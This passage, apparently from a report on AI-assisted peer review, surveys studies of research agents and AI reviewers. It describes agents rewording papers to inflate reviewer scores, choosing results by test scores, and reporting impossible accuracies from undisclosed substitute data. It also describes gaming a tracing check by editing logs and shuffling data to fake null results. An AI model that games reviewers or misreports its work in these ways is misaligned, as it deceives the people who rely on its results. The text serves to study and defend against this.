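where *s* stands for the study, including its results. The result gap compares different results for the same study, while this test compares different descriptions of the same results.

### Sixty rewritten conference papers

Baumann and colleagues ran such a test on the 60 ICLR 2026 papers whose AI and human reviews they had compared. They gave a language model each paper's source text and an AI review of it, and asked the model to rewrite the paper. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the rewritten papers. The team tried four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5), giving 24 combinations.

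Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Each of the three reviewers raised more scores than it lowered, so a panel of them would not have removed the effect. One prompt openly told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer, but scores also rose with the other prompts. The GPT reviewers tended to give larger increases than Claude, perhaps because models favor text from their own family.

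Some of the rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support. A reviewer that rewarded these additions failed to detect unsupported claims, which is a different fault from being swayed by style. The 0.45-point increase may reflect both faults.

The papers also became more alike. When Baumann and colleagues compared abstracts and introductions across papers, the average similarity had risen from 0.497 to 0.529. They warn that widespread rewriting would push scientific prose toward the style AI reviewers reward. Automated reviews already resemble one another more than human reviews do, so papers and reviews could both become more uniform.

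### Which aspects of the writing matter

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six aspects of scientific writing separately. They chose 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, spread evenly over six ranges of human scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each original paper to have more of one aspect and, separately, to have less of it. The researchers told the models to preserve the methods, reported values and findings, and used software to check that citations, equations and code were intact. Further rewrites that changed all six aspects at once brought the collection to 4,200 manuscripts.

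Five models reviewed the papers under a standard prompt and a strict one. The table shows the average change from the original paper's score across all reviewers, rewriting models and prompts.

| Aspect of the writing | Change with more of it | Change with less of it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable comparisons in the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertive claims, including claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
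| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Reviewers responded mainly to how strong, new and widely applicable the work sounded. Elaborate language made almost no difference. Versions that emphasized their evidence were 13 percentage points more likely to score at least 6, the mark for an acceptable paper, than versions that played it down. For novelty and breadth, restrained wording lowered scores more than assertive wording raised them, which fits the penalties for cautious writing in earlier experiments.

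An author might reply that a better-written paper deserves a better score. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that revises only a paper's text, using criteria chosen to predict citations. Human experts preferred the revised version to the original 79% of the time, so automated rewriting can make papers more appealing to people too.

Clearer prose should mainly raise a paper's score for presentation. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, however, changes in the overall score usually went with changes in soundness and contribution. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored GPT-5.5's rewrites with the strict prompt, the change in overall score had a correlation of 0.63 with the change in soundness and 0.80 with the change in contribution, but only 0.16 with the change in presentation. Giving presentation its own score is therefore not enough to keep wording from affecting a score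 for method.

The rewriting model also mattered. When Opus 4.8 pushed all six aspects in the direction expected to help, scores rose by an average of 0.38 points. With GPT-5.5 they rose by only 0.03, although the older GPT-5.4 had produced clear gains for Baumann and colleagues. This may be because GPT-5.5 was told to stay within the limits of the evidence and had not seen a review. A reviewer that resists one model's rewrites may still give higher scores to another's.

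The gain depended heavily on the first score. After the combined rewrite, papers that an AI reviewer had first scored between 1 and 3 gained 1.42 points on average, while those it had scored between 8 and 10 lost 0.88. Chance probably explains part of this pattern, because a paper with an unluckily low first score will usually score higher the second time, even if it is unchanged. An experiment that starts only with papers the reviewer rejected will therefore exaggerate the effect of rewriting unless it also includes repeat reviews of unchanged papers.

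Both experiments used only machine-learning papers. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in 100 papers from several disciplines. In that study, changing only the abstract could raise the score for soundness.

### A stricter prompt

The strict prompt told reviewers to require concrete evidence for high ratings and to reward presentation only if it changed their scientific assessment. It lowered the average score of the rewritten papers from 6.30 to 4.93 but did not make reviewers less sensitive to wording.

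Across the six aspects, the average difference between the two opposing versions was 0.27 points with the standard prompt and 0.34 with the strict one. The difference for emphasis on evidence was larger, at about 0.47 with the standard prompt and 0.72 with the strict one. A reviewer told to look for strong evidence may rely more on how the author describes the evidence.

Li and colleagues conclude that strictness had no consistent effect on sensitivity, partly because the reviewers reacted differently. They also note that the average effect of all the rewrites stayed close to zero under both prompts. But that average mixes versions meant to raise scores with versions meant to lower them, so their effects can cancel out. The difference between opposing versions is a better measure, and it gives no sign that the strict prompt helped.

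### The reward for a positive result, without the result

Wording can affect publication bias because reviewers learn about a result from the author's description. In the tutoring example, suppose the study estimates a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 2, which is a null result. The author could write that the study detected no significant gain, or that pupils gained 3 points, as earlier research had predicted. Both statements are true, but a careless reader could take the second for a positive result.

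If a positive result is worth 1 point and the second description raises the reviewer's estimated probability of a positive result from 0.1 to 0.6, its author gains half a point on average from the same data. A research agent trained on such scores could learn to collect part of the reward by making null results sound positive, without inventing results or running extra experiments.

A reviewer can resist this by classifying the result from the reported numbers instead of the paper's description. Here the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the reviewer would classify the result as null. This check works only if the paper reports the standard error. It stops an author from raising the score by presenting a null result as positive, but it does not remove the preference for positive results.

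Results-blind scoring goes further, because a plan contains no new evidence to emphasize. But plans still contain claims about how original the work is and how widely its conclusions will apply. In finished papers, assertiveness and breadth changed scores by 0.54 and 0.43 points. Li and colleagues did not test plans, where the effects could be smaller or larger.

### Sending comments back to the author

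An author can use a critic's comments to repair the study or merely to reword the paper. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can do both. Its agent revises a paper's code, runs new experiments and edits the manuscript, but must keep the central contribution. A reviewer with no memory of earlier versions then comments on the new one, and the agent uses those comments in the next round.

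They ran five rounds of revision on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected and five borderline. In the main experiment, the original human reviews guided the first round and the AI reviewer guided the rest. The AI reviewer gave the originals an average of 5.37 and the best revision of each paper 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. A separate reviewer from Stanford, whose comments the agent never saw, also scored the revisions higher, but by only 0.65 points. Some of the larger gain may come from tailoring the papers to the AI reviewer that guided the revisions, though the two reviewers may also use the scale differently.

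Choosing the best revision inflates both figures. If an unchanged paper's scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of five scores would be about 0.58 points above average by chance. Chance does not explain the whole increase, because average scores also rose over the rounds with both reviewers. Papers also improved more when reviews guided the agent's revisions than when the agent received the same general instructions every time.

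The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or weak evidence, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. Weaknesses in execution also include unclear writing and unsupported claims, so some of the 128 repairs may have changed only the text. The agent resolved so few weaknesses in the idea partly because it had to leave a weakness unresolved if fixing it meant changing the central contribution.

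The surviving objections about novelty were mostly well founded. Of the 17 in the final reviews, 14 cited specific earlier work, and Vats and colleagues confirmed that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections. This reviewer could search about a million papers, while the reviewers in the experiment by Li and colleagues had no search tools. Giving a reviewer access to the literature may make it harder for an author to raise a score just by claiming novelty.

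Evidence is mixed on whether reviewer comments help raise a paper's score when only the text can change. Li and colleagues had models rewrite papers a second time, either with a review or without one. The versions written with a review scored 0.04 points lower on average, but the review came from the same model that did the rewriting, so it contained little information about other reviewers' criteria. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting papers over several rounds with the scoring reviewer's comments raised scores by an average of 1.21 points, with the evidence unchanged. It also found that reviewers could mistake text that appeared to address a limitation for a solution to it.

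Experimenters could separate the effect of rewording from the effect of better evidence by scoring all four combinations of old and new evidence with old and new wording. Suppose the original scores 5.0, the original evidence in the new wording scores 5.5, the new evidence in the old wording scores 5.4, and the full revision scores 5.9. Rewording then accounts for 0.5 points and better evidence for 0.4. If developers trained an agent on the whole gain of 0.9, more than half the reward would be for rewording.

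Even the part of a score increase that comes from new evidence needs checking, because an agent asked for another comparison could run several and report only the one that favors its method.

### Defenses against rewriting

One defense is to score a structured extract instead of the paper. The extract might list the question, design, sample size, number of tests, estimates and standard errors, with no room for persuasive prose. This should work best for facts with a standard format. It is less suitable for checking whether the conclusions follow from the results, which requires reading the argument. The extract could also be wrong. An agent filling it in for its own paper could enter false values, and a separate model could make mistakes or copy the paper's slant.

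Even converting a file to another format can introduce errors. When Vats and colleagues converted papers directly from their source files, the conversion broke tables and formulas, and the reviewer misreported numbers. Its reviews scored 0.463 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.575 when it read text recovered from the finished PDF.

Developers can instead keep the prose but put every paper into the same style before review. This makes sense for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five models chose the more elaborately formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for people. It recommends standardizing the format or telling models to ignore it. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the preference but did not eliminate it.

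Other grading errors persist when the style changes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote in a standard form 72 student mathematics answers that a model had seriously misgraded. The model still seriously misgraded 88.9% of them. Developers can also leave the text unchanged and subtract from the score the estimated effect of features such as length and headings, but *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) found this largely ineffective against authors who adapted their style to the grader.

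The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why standardizing style may not be enough for research papers. Vocabulary and sentence structure are easy to standardize but had almost no effect on scores. Emphasis on evidence had the largest effect and is much harder to standardize, because someone has to decide which comparisons deserve attention.

A third option is to withhold detailed comments. This makes it harder for an author to write for a particular reviewer, but it also removes advice that could improve the study. Withholding comments offers little protection during training, since an agent can learn from the score alone. A compromise is to return only requests for specific experiments or missing information, and have a different reviewer assign the final score. The smaller gain from the Stanford reviewer suggests that this could help, but it would not fully solve the problem, because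 the rewrites by Baumann and colleagues raised scores with all three reviewers.

Developers can also test a reviewer on rewritten papers before using it. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to require such tests, set acceptable false-positive rates for error-finding tools, and publicly disclose the models and prompts. A good test would use several rewriting models, rewrite papers both to raise and to lower their scores, and include repeat reviews of unchanged papers. It should also include papers with real flaws, to check that the reviewer can still tell sound work from unsound.

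### Whether to use a reviewer that can be gamed

Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not write paper reviews. They say automated reviewing must, at minimum, preserve the variety of expert opinion and ensure that authors cannot easily raise scores without improving the science. Meeting both conditions would still leave questions about accountability and oversight.

Human reviewers can also be biased and inconsistent, but Baumann and colleagues argue that people's errors differ and partly cancel out, while AI reviewers share many of theirs. A single rewrite can raise scores from several models, whereas an author who learns to persuade one human referee has no universal method for persuading others.

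Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, agrees that gaming is a serious concern but considers it impossible to build a reviewer that nobody can game. Scientific quality is hard to observe, so any automated reviewer must rely on visible signals, such as whether a result holds up under different analyses. Once those signals bring rewards, authors will put more effort into them and less into equally valuable work that the reviewer does not measure, such as developing better theories.

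Hullman therefore asks developers to state what each signal is meant to indicate, which decision it should inform, when it fails, how people might misread it and how authors are likely to adapt to it. In one worked example, based on a model fitted to psychology studies, the signal is statistical significance. Knowing whether a result was significant helped with decisions that depended on the size of the true effect relative to the noise, but added nothing to decisions about whether the reported direction of the effect was correct.

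The two positions are closer than they seem. Baumann and colleagues' formal condition is that a system must not be "trivially manipulable", which allows for some gaming. Hullman reads them as demanding a reviewer that is impossible to game, and they do use the term "non-gameability". They still disagree about what to do for now. Baumann and colleagues would keep AI out of judgments that affect acceptance until it passes their tests, while Hullman would allow its use if developers spell out the trade-offs.

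Baumann and colleagues spent about $0.25 per paper to gain 0.45 points by rewriting. Vats and colleagues spent about $65 per paper to gain 1.16 points with five rounds of revision and new experiments. Rewriting gained roughly 100 times as many points per dollar, though the two studies used different papers and reviewers. A research agent that had to pay for its computing time during training would therefore have good reason to try rewriting before running new experiments.

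The gains from rewriting may run out, however. When Li and colleagues had Opus 4.8 rewrite papers repeatedly, most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. If better wording raised every agent's scores equally, the ranking of their papers would not change, and further gains would have to come from better research or from false claims. But an agent in training can keep finding new ways to raise its reviewer's scores, so the limit seen with a fixed prompt may not apply to it.

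A list of known trade-offs would not stop an agent from exploiting them, and a reviewer that passes a test before training may fail it later. Developers could repeat the test during training by having another model rewrite the agent's latest papers in plain language. If the agent's own versions increasingly outscore the plain ones, and human readers do not find them clearer, the agent is probably learning to write in ways that raise the reviewer's scores.

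## Re-running code and tracing reported numbers

An agent can rewrite its paper without changing the code, data files or run log (the record of everything it tried), and developers can check these directly. Some execution checks only confirm that a program works, while others repeat the whole study on new data.

### Six checks and one false positive

Suppose an agent studies a tutoring program that has no effect on exam scores. It analyzes one dataset in ten ways, varying which pupils it excludes, which background factors it adjusts for and which exam it uses. Nine analyses find no significant effect. The tenth finds a statistically significant gain of 4.4 points (standard error 2), and the agent writes a paper about that analysis alone.

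| Check | What it establishes | Does the paper pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code | The program finishes without crashing | Yes |
| Compare the output with the paper | The code produces the reported numbers | Yes |
| Trace each number to a source file | The paper agrees with the stored results | Yes |
| Repeat the analysis on data the agent never saw | The result is not peculiar to one dataset | Rarely |
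| Try other reasonable analyses | The result does not depend on one choice | Rarely |
| Read the run log | How many analyses the agent ran and left out | No, if the log is complete |

The paper passes the first three checks because the agent invented nothing. The paper's code produces a gain of 4.4 points, and that number is in the results file.

With new pupils, the same analysis would show a significant gain only 2.5% of the time. (The other half of the usual 5% error rate is apparent losses.) But a true claim can also fail on new data. If tutoring really raised scores by 4 points, a new sample of the same size would miss the effect about half the time. A sample four times as large would detect it about 98% of the time, so this check needs plenty of data to be fair.

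A checker who tries other analyses will find the problem if those include some of the nine that failed. The run log is the most direct way to find it, because it shows that ten analyses were run. After a Bonferroni correction for all ten, the result is no longer significant.

### Selection inside two research agents

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether research agents select results in this way. They studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task they invented so that it could not have appeared in the agents' training data. The agents had to develop a method for predicting whether a row of colored shapes is labeled "accept" or "reject". A hidden rule determines the label by combining several conditions, such as exactly three triangles, an even number of squares and a red shape in fourth place.

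Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit methods to the training data, choose among them using the validation data, and measure the chosen method once on the test data. If an agent instead chooses the method with the best test score, that score will tend to be too high. Suppose five methods are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. The best of their five scores will be about 5 points too high on average with 100 test items, and about half a point too high with 10,000.

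Luo and colleagues took 20 projects from each system and picked five candidate results from each project, ranked from best to worst on the training, validation and test data. They had the system choose the most promising candidate. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and had the system choose again. They had the system make each choice ten times.

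| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the weakest training and validation scores about half the time once that candidate had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made similar choices whether or not that candidate had the best one. The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how often they change it in normal use, because real candidates rarely do so badly on validation data and so well on test data.

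The other tests found less evidence of deliberate cheating. Neither system trained on the test data or reported only the more flattering of two metrics, although Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended on which one the prompt listed first. When asked to choose four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when it could not.

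Both systems sometimes replaced the data they were supposed to use. To detect misuse of the test data, Luo and colleagues had flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, which limited honest accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy of at least 97% in four of 20 runs. In these runs it tended to use a smaller sample or a dataset it had created itself, and its papers did not always disclose this. Re-running the same code would reproduce the impossible score, so a checker also has to confirm that the program reads the right data.

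#### Auditing with and without the records

Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of problem. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. The model judged each project from the paper alone, and again with the run logs and code. The table shows its recall and false-positive rate, and the *d′* they imply.

| Problem | Paper alone | *d′* | Paper, logs and code | *d′* |
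|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 67%, 52% | 0.39 | 87%, 42% | 1.33 |
| Leaking test data into training | 47%, 56% | −0.23 | 83%, 22% | 1.73 |
| Misusing metrics | 42%, 44% | −0.05 | 76%, 29% | 1.26 |
| Reporting only the best test results | 32%, 25% | 0.21 | 67%, 27% | 1.05 |
| All four | 47%, 44% | 0.07 | 78%, 30% | 1.31 |

The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. In the experiments on critics and panels, stricter prompts and repeated readings improved *d′* much less.

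If a flagged study loses 4 points, an agent that reports only its best result loses an average of 0.28 points when the auditor reads only the paper, and 1.6 points when the auditor also reads the logs and code. In the earlier example, searching through ten tests gained an agent 0.7 points, so the agent would have an incentive to search only if the auditor read just the paper.

These figures may not hold in ordinary use. The auditor's prompts specified which problem to look for. Some problems were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them and edited the logs to match. They also warn that the method may miss misconduct that the logs don't record. Even when it had every record, the auditor wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the projects in which the agents had not selected their results.

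#### What newer systems do

Nobody appears to have repeated the selection test on newer versions of these two systems, so it is unclear whether they still choose results by their test scores. Some later designs separate the search from the final test. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes an agent that logs its search and is then tested again on data held back until the search is over. In the paper's example, agents looked for better ways to combine economic forecasts and found methods that improved on the original study's benchmarks.

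Held-back data protects against selection only while the agent learns nothing from it. If developers test every paper on the same held-back data and use the outcome as a training reward, the agent will gradually learn what works on that particular data. Developers would need to replace the data from time to time or limit how often the agent receives a result.

### Tracing numbers to their source

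Dong, whose code audit appeared in the section on critics, also studied how well software can check the numbers in a report. In the system Dong tested, the model gives each number a note that names a source file and quotes the relevant passage. Ordinary code then opens the file, finds the passage and checks that the number matches.

Dong built 74 short reports on correct scientific programs. Each came with the program, its inputs, a log of the run and a file of results. Dong then made a faulty copy of each report. In 49 copies, the files did not match, for instance because a number had the wrong sign or two digits were swapped in the report. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same false number into the log, the results file and the report. The false number was either 5% off or a thousand times too large or small.

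The tracing program flagged all 49 inconsistent reports, none of the 25 consistent fabrications and none of the clean reports. It could not detect the fabrications because their files all agreed with one another. A model auditor that read each report four times flagged 23 of the 25. Its reasoning was sound in 21 cases, and it had usually worked out the answer from the code. For example, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, while one report gave 1,000. The other two flags were based on faulty calculations.

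The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean reports. Four of these flags were mistaken, but eight pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a wrong unit. Assuming that every clean report was flawless would have overstated the model's false-positive rate.

Re-running the programs caught 70 of the 74 faulty reports. In the other four, the correct answer was so close to zero that the error fell within the rounding tolerance. Re-running therefore catches most of the fabrications that tracing misses, and tracing is useful mainly when another run would be slow, expensive or impossible.

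The model auditor may also do worse on larger projects. Dong's programs produced a single number or a short list, which a capable model could sometimes calculate by hand, but it could not calculate the results of a week of neural-network training that way. It could still read the code. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers with access to a paper's code discovered bugs and data leakage that were not apparent from the manuscript. But in research that Dong cites, the best models detected only 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code.

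#### Gaming the tracing program

An agent that knows how tracing works can pass the check by changing the log to match a false number. Dong acknowledges that publishing the weakness could help people exploit it. The defense is to keep the log where the agent cannot edit it, or to re-run a random sample of programs.

Authors can also run a checking tool before they submit. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models a tool that looks for flaws by fixed rules and authors who can put effort into repairing whatever it would find. If repairs take a lot of effort, nobody makes them, and the tool still distinguishes strong papers from weak ones. If they take moderate effort, some authors make them. If they take little effort, every flagged author may make them, and readers can then infer little about the rest of a paper from the fact that it passed.

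When an author corrects a genuine mistake, the paper improves. But a research agent can make most repairs with almost no effort, so developers should expect nearly all its papers to pass a familiar check. They can still use the check to keep errors out, but it will give them little help in ranking the papers that pass.

### Faults in the data

A correct program still produces wrong results if its data are faulty, and neither re-running it nor tracing its output will reveal the mistake. Dong found that a rule-based program and a language model together caught more faulty datasets than either did alone (discussed in the section on panels). The test used 280 small datasets on concrete, airfoil noise, power-plant output and superconductors, and half of the datasets contained one of seven planted faults.

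Only 45 of the 140 faulty datasets were flagged by both checkers. The program reliably caught duplicated rows, negative values that should have been positive, codes for missing data and improper rounding, because it had a rule for each. The model found none of the 20 datasets with duplicated rows. It did better than the program on some datasets with mixed units or swapped columns, where finding the error depended on what the numbers meant. In one case, Dong had converted an average atomic radius to a different unit, and the model flagged the result on the grounds that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometers could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometers.

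Neither checker detected any of the 20 datasets in which Dong had shuffled the outcome among 30% of the rows. Every value still looks normal, but many outcomes are in the wrong row. This weakens the link between the outcome and its causes, so it will tend to produce false null results.

### Papers that passed automated review

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) examined what automated reviewers accept when they judge manuscripts without re-running the experiments. The researchers took eight papers that had won outstanding-paper awards at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, reduced each to its hypotheses, experimental design, measures and main findings, and gave these outlines to six research agents. In 48 attempts, the agents produced 45 papers, eight of which were too short to review. Three automated reviewers, built for a conference on AI-written research, assessed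 the other 37 and accepted ten.

Three human experts then reviewed each accepted paper. They mostly rated the papers between borderline reject and reject, and 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The correlation between human and automated reviewers was only 0.29 for overall ratings and 0.77 for soundness scores. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on ten papers.

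One accepted paper still had placeholders in place of the dataset and metric names, and it described a component that was missing from the code. All three experts gave it the lowest possible rating. A program that required a source for every reported number would have stopped this paper without assessing its quality.

Another system, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental results in them are invented. Yet only 33% of the human reviews of its accepted papers reported fabricated or unsupported claims, the lowest share among the four systems with an accepted paper. Experts reading a fluent paper can miss fabrication that they would discover immediately if they asked for the code.

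The 59% figure is a share of reviews, not of papers, and it combines invented results with claims that merely lacked support. Gaddipati and colleagues did not re-run the experiments to confirm the experts' suspicions. The experts knew that AI had written the papers. They did not read the 27 papers that the automated reviewers had rejected, so the study cannot show whether those reviewers rejected fabricated work more often than honest work.

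### Re-analysis under many specifications

A specification is one complete set of choices about how to analyze the data. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable specification. Five choices with three options each give 3⁵, or 243, specifications. Human researchers seldom had time for this, but according to *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), it is now trivial to have a coding agent replicate a paper's analysis and add variations.

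Results can vary widely with analytical choices. A political science project described in The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* varied the control variables, sample, outcome definitions and two technical features of the statistical models. For many variables commonly used to support empirical claims, some specifications produced a significant positive effect and others a significant negative one.

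A multiverse analysis would show readers of the tutoring paper that the gain appears in only one of ten specifications. But an agent that chooses which extra analyses to report can search for ones that agree with its main result. Sekeres models this problem in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*. Suppose a journal requires three favorable analyses and half of all hypotheses are true. Each analysis independently comes out favorable 50% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The table shows how the value of the requirement falls as authors try more analyses.

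| Analyses tried | True hypotheses that meet the requirement | False hypotheses that meet it | Chance that a hypothesis meeting it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 46% | 69% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 88% | 53% |

The published paper shows three favorable analyses however many were tried. After 100 attempts, those three provide almost no evidence for the hypothesis. The journal could make its requirement informative again by raising the required number as analyses become easier to run. If it expected authors to try 100 analyses and required 20 favorable ones, fewer than one false hypothesis in a million would qualify.

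#### From 50 checks to 7,000

Fishman and Sekeres applied this reasoning to economics. According to Hullman, they argue that an economics paper would need about 7,000 checks, rather than the roughly 50 now common, to keep the same rate of false discoveries. dyb explains the figure in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a blog summary of their working paper. An AI pipeline reproduced a baseline analysis in 14 minutes, while the fastest comparable human re-analysis took 40 hours. That makes testing about 170 times faster, and in their model the number of required checks rises almost in proportion to this speedup.

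The estimate depends on a single comparison of times and a simplified model of how analyses are related. According to the same summary, Fishman and Sekeres use the figure of 7,000 checks to argue that counting checks chosen by the author no longer works, and that journals should audit a list of analyses fixed in advance. They do not propose that journals demand 7,000 checks.

Random selection makes such an audit much smaller. In Sekeres's model, the editor picks analyses at random from the list, so it doesn't matter how many the author has already tried. With the numbers above, one favorable random analysis raises the chance that the hypothesis is true from 50% to 91%, and two raise it to 99%. If the list for the tutoring study consisted of the agent's ten analyses, there would be a 90% chance of picking one that found nothing on a single random draw.

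The author must have no control over the list after seeing any results. Sekeres says the model does not cover authors who use their knowledge of what will pass to choose their hypothesis or influence which analyses count as reasonable. The model also assumes that the number of reasonable analyses is limited, which may not be true in practice.

People or models re-analyzing a study can also search selectively. Brodeur (2026), reporting on a large reproduction project in *Nature*, warns that some re-analysts may look for specifications that make a significant result disappear. A critic rewarded for overturning findings would have the same incentive, so its choice of analyses needs the same controls as the author's.

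Another approach is to correct the statistics for the agent's search. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that ordinary significance tests assume a researcher chose the hypothesis before looking at the data, while coding agents typically take in a lot of information first. It proposes using the code that agents produce to detect and adjust for the effects of their searching. This could help when the log is missing, since the method relies on how agents behave rather than on a complete record of one agent's work.

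### Honest papers and good science

Hullman divides automated checks into integrity filters and epistemic filters. Integrity filters test whether a paper is what it claims to be, for instance by checking that its code reproduces its results and that its citations exist. Epistemic filters are meant to judge whether the research is good, using signals such as success on new data, agreement across many analyses or preregistration. Hullman thinks current AI is well suited to integrity checks but objects to developers treating the epistemic signals as general measures of quality.

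A false result can hold up repeatedly. If an agent tuned its own method carefully and an older one badly, its method may outperform the older one on every new dataset. A true result can also fail because the new test is too small or the author made a broad claim about an effect that occurs only in narrow conditions.

The share of specifications that support a claim is also easy to misread as the probability that the claim is true. Suppose tutors mostly work with struggling pupils, so only analyses that adjust for earlier grades are valid, and these make up 81 of the 243 specifications. If the real benefit appears in all 81 and in no others, only a third of the specifications support the claim, even though every valid one does. Someone has to decide which specifications to include, and experts in the same field often disagree.

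The value of a signal also depends on the decision. In Hullman's psychology example, neither a successful replication nor a significant result helped reviewers decide whether to trust the direction of an effect. About 78% of the estimates already had the right direction, and a failed replication did not lower that chance enough to change the best decision.

Rewarding such signals could also steer researchers away from new ideas whose early gains are uneven. Hullman suggests that a filter favoring methods that work under every condition could have discouraged early work on language models.

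Developers can re-run code and trace reported numbers to rule out false claims without treating a pass as evidence that the research is important. A research agent's training reward should depend on whether its results are real, even if another part of the reward has to measure whether they matter.

They can also point out that the run log is mainly an integrity check. The tutoring paper is misleading because it presents one analysis and hides nine. A reader can show this without deciding which of the ten is best or whether tutoring is worth studying. Hullman's criticism applies much more strongly to a score based on the share of analyses that agree.

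A third reply is to show the analyses to reviewers without turning them into a score. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which re-analyzed ten papers, proposes that a system first confirm the headline estimates and then give referees a short list of the analysis choices that change the conclusion. Authors could explain why an alternative is unsuitable or accept that their conclusion depends on the choice. Ten papers were too few to estimate how often the system raises false alarms.

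Hullman doubts that human judgment fully solves the problem. Reviewers tend to rely too much on a tool's warnings, especially when they lack time to check each one. If the tool's designers cannot say what a warning means, reviewers are unlikely to know either.

### Effects on the result gap

Checks that run code and compare numbers treat positive and null results alike. A program verifies an estimated gain of 4.4 points the same way as a gain of 0.3, but a model auditor, like any other critic, might be more suspicious of one result than the other.

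These checks reduce the reward for false positives but don't remove the reviewer's preference for positive results. Suppose a reviewer adds 2 points for a positive result and an agent runs 100 studies. In 30 of them the treatment works and the agent always detects the effect. In the other 70 the treatment does nothing. With one test per study, about 34 results are positive and the average bonus is 0.67 points. If the agent runs ten independent tests on each useless treatment and reports the best, about 58 results are positive and the average bonus is 1.16 points.

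A complete run log would let developers correct for the extra tests and bring the bonus back to about 0.67. But a sound null study would still score 2 points less than an equally sound positive one, so the agent would gain by choosing questions likely to have positive answers.

Checking whether a result survives can even widen the gap. Sekeres's editor publishes a study only if the hypothesis is probably true, so a careful study that finds no effect will be rejected. A score based on the share of specifications with a significant effect has the same flaw, because a true null result scores close to zero.

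A null result needs its own test, and Fitzgerald's *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* argues for equivalence testing, which checks whether a study can rule out any effect large enough to matter. Suppose a gain or loss of 3 points would matter to schools. The standard method checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. A study with an estimate of zero and a standard error of 2 fails, because its interval runs from about −3.3 to 3.3. With a standard error of 1, the interval runs from about −1.6 to 1.6 and the study passes. Developers could then check whether that conclusion also holds on new data and in other analyses.

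Rewarding precise null results would create a new way to cheat. An agent could shuffle the exam scores among all the pupils, which would produce an estimate near zero with about the same standard error. The code would run, the reported numbers would match its output, and the study would probably pass the equivalence test. Developers could guard against this with a positive control like those in registered reports. They would add a known effect to the original data and check that the agent's entire analysis detects it.
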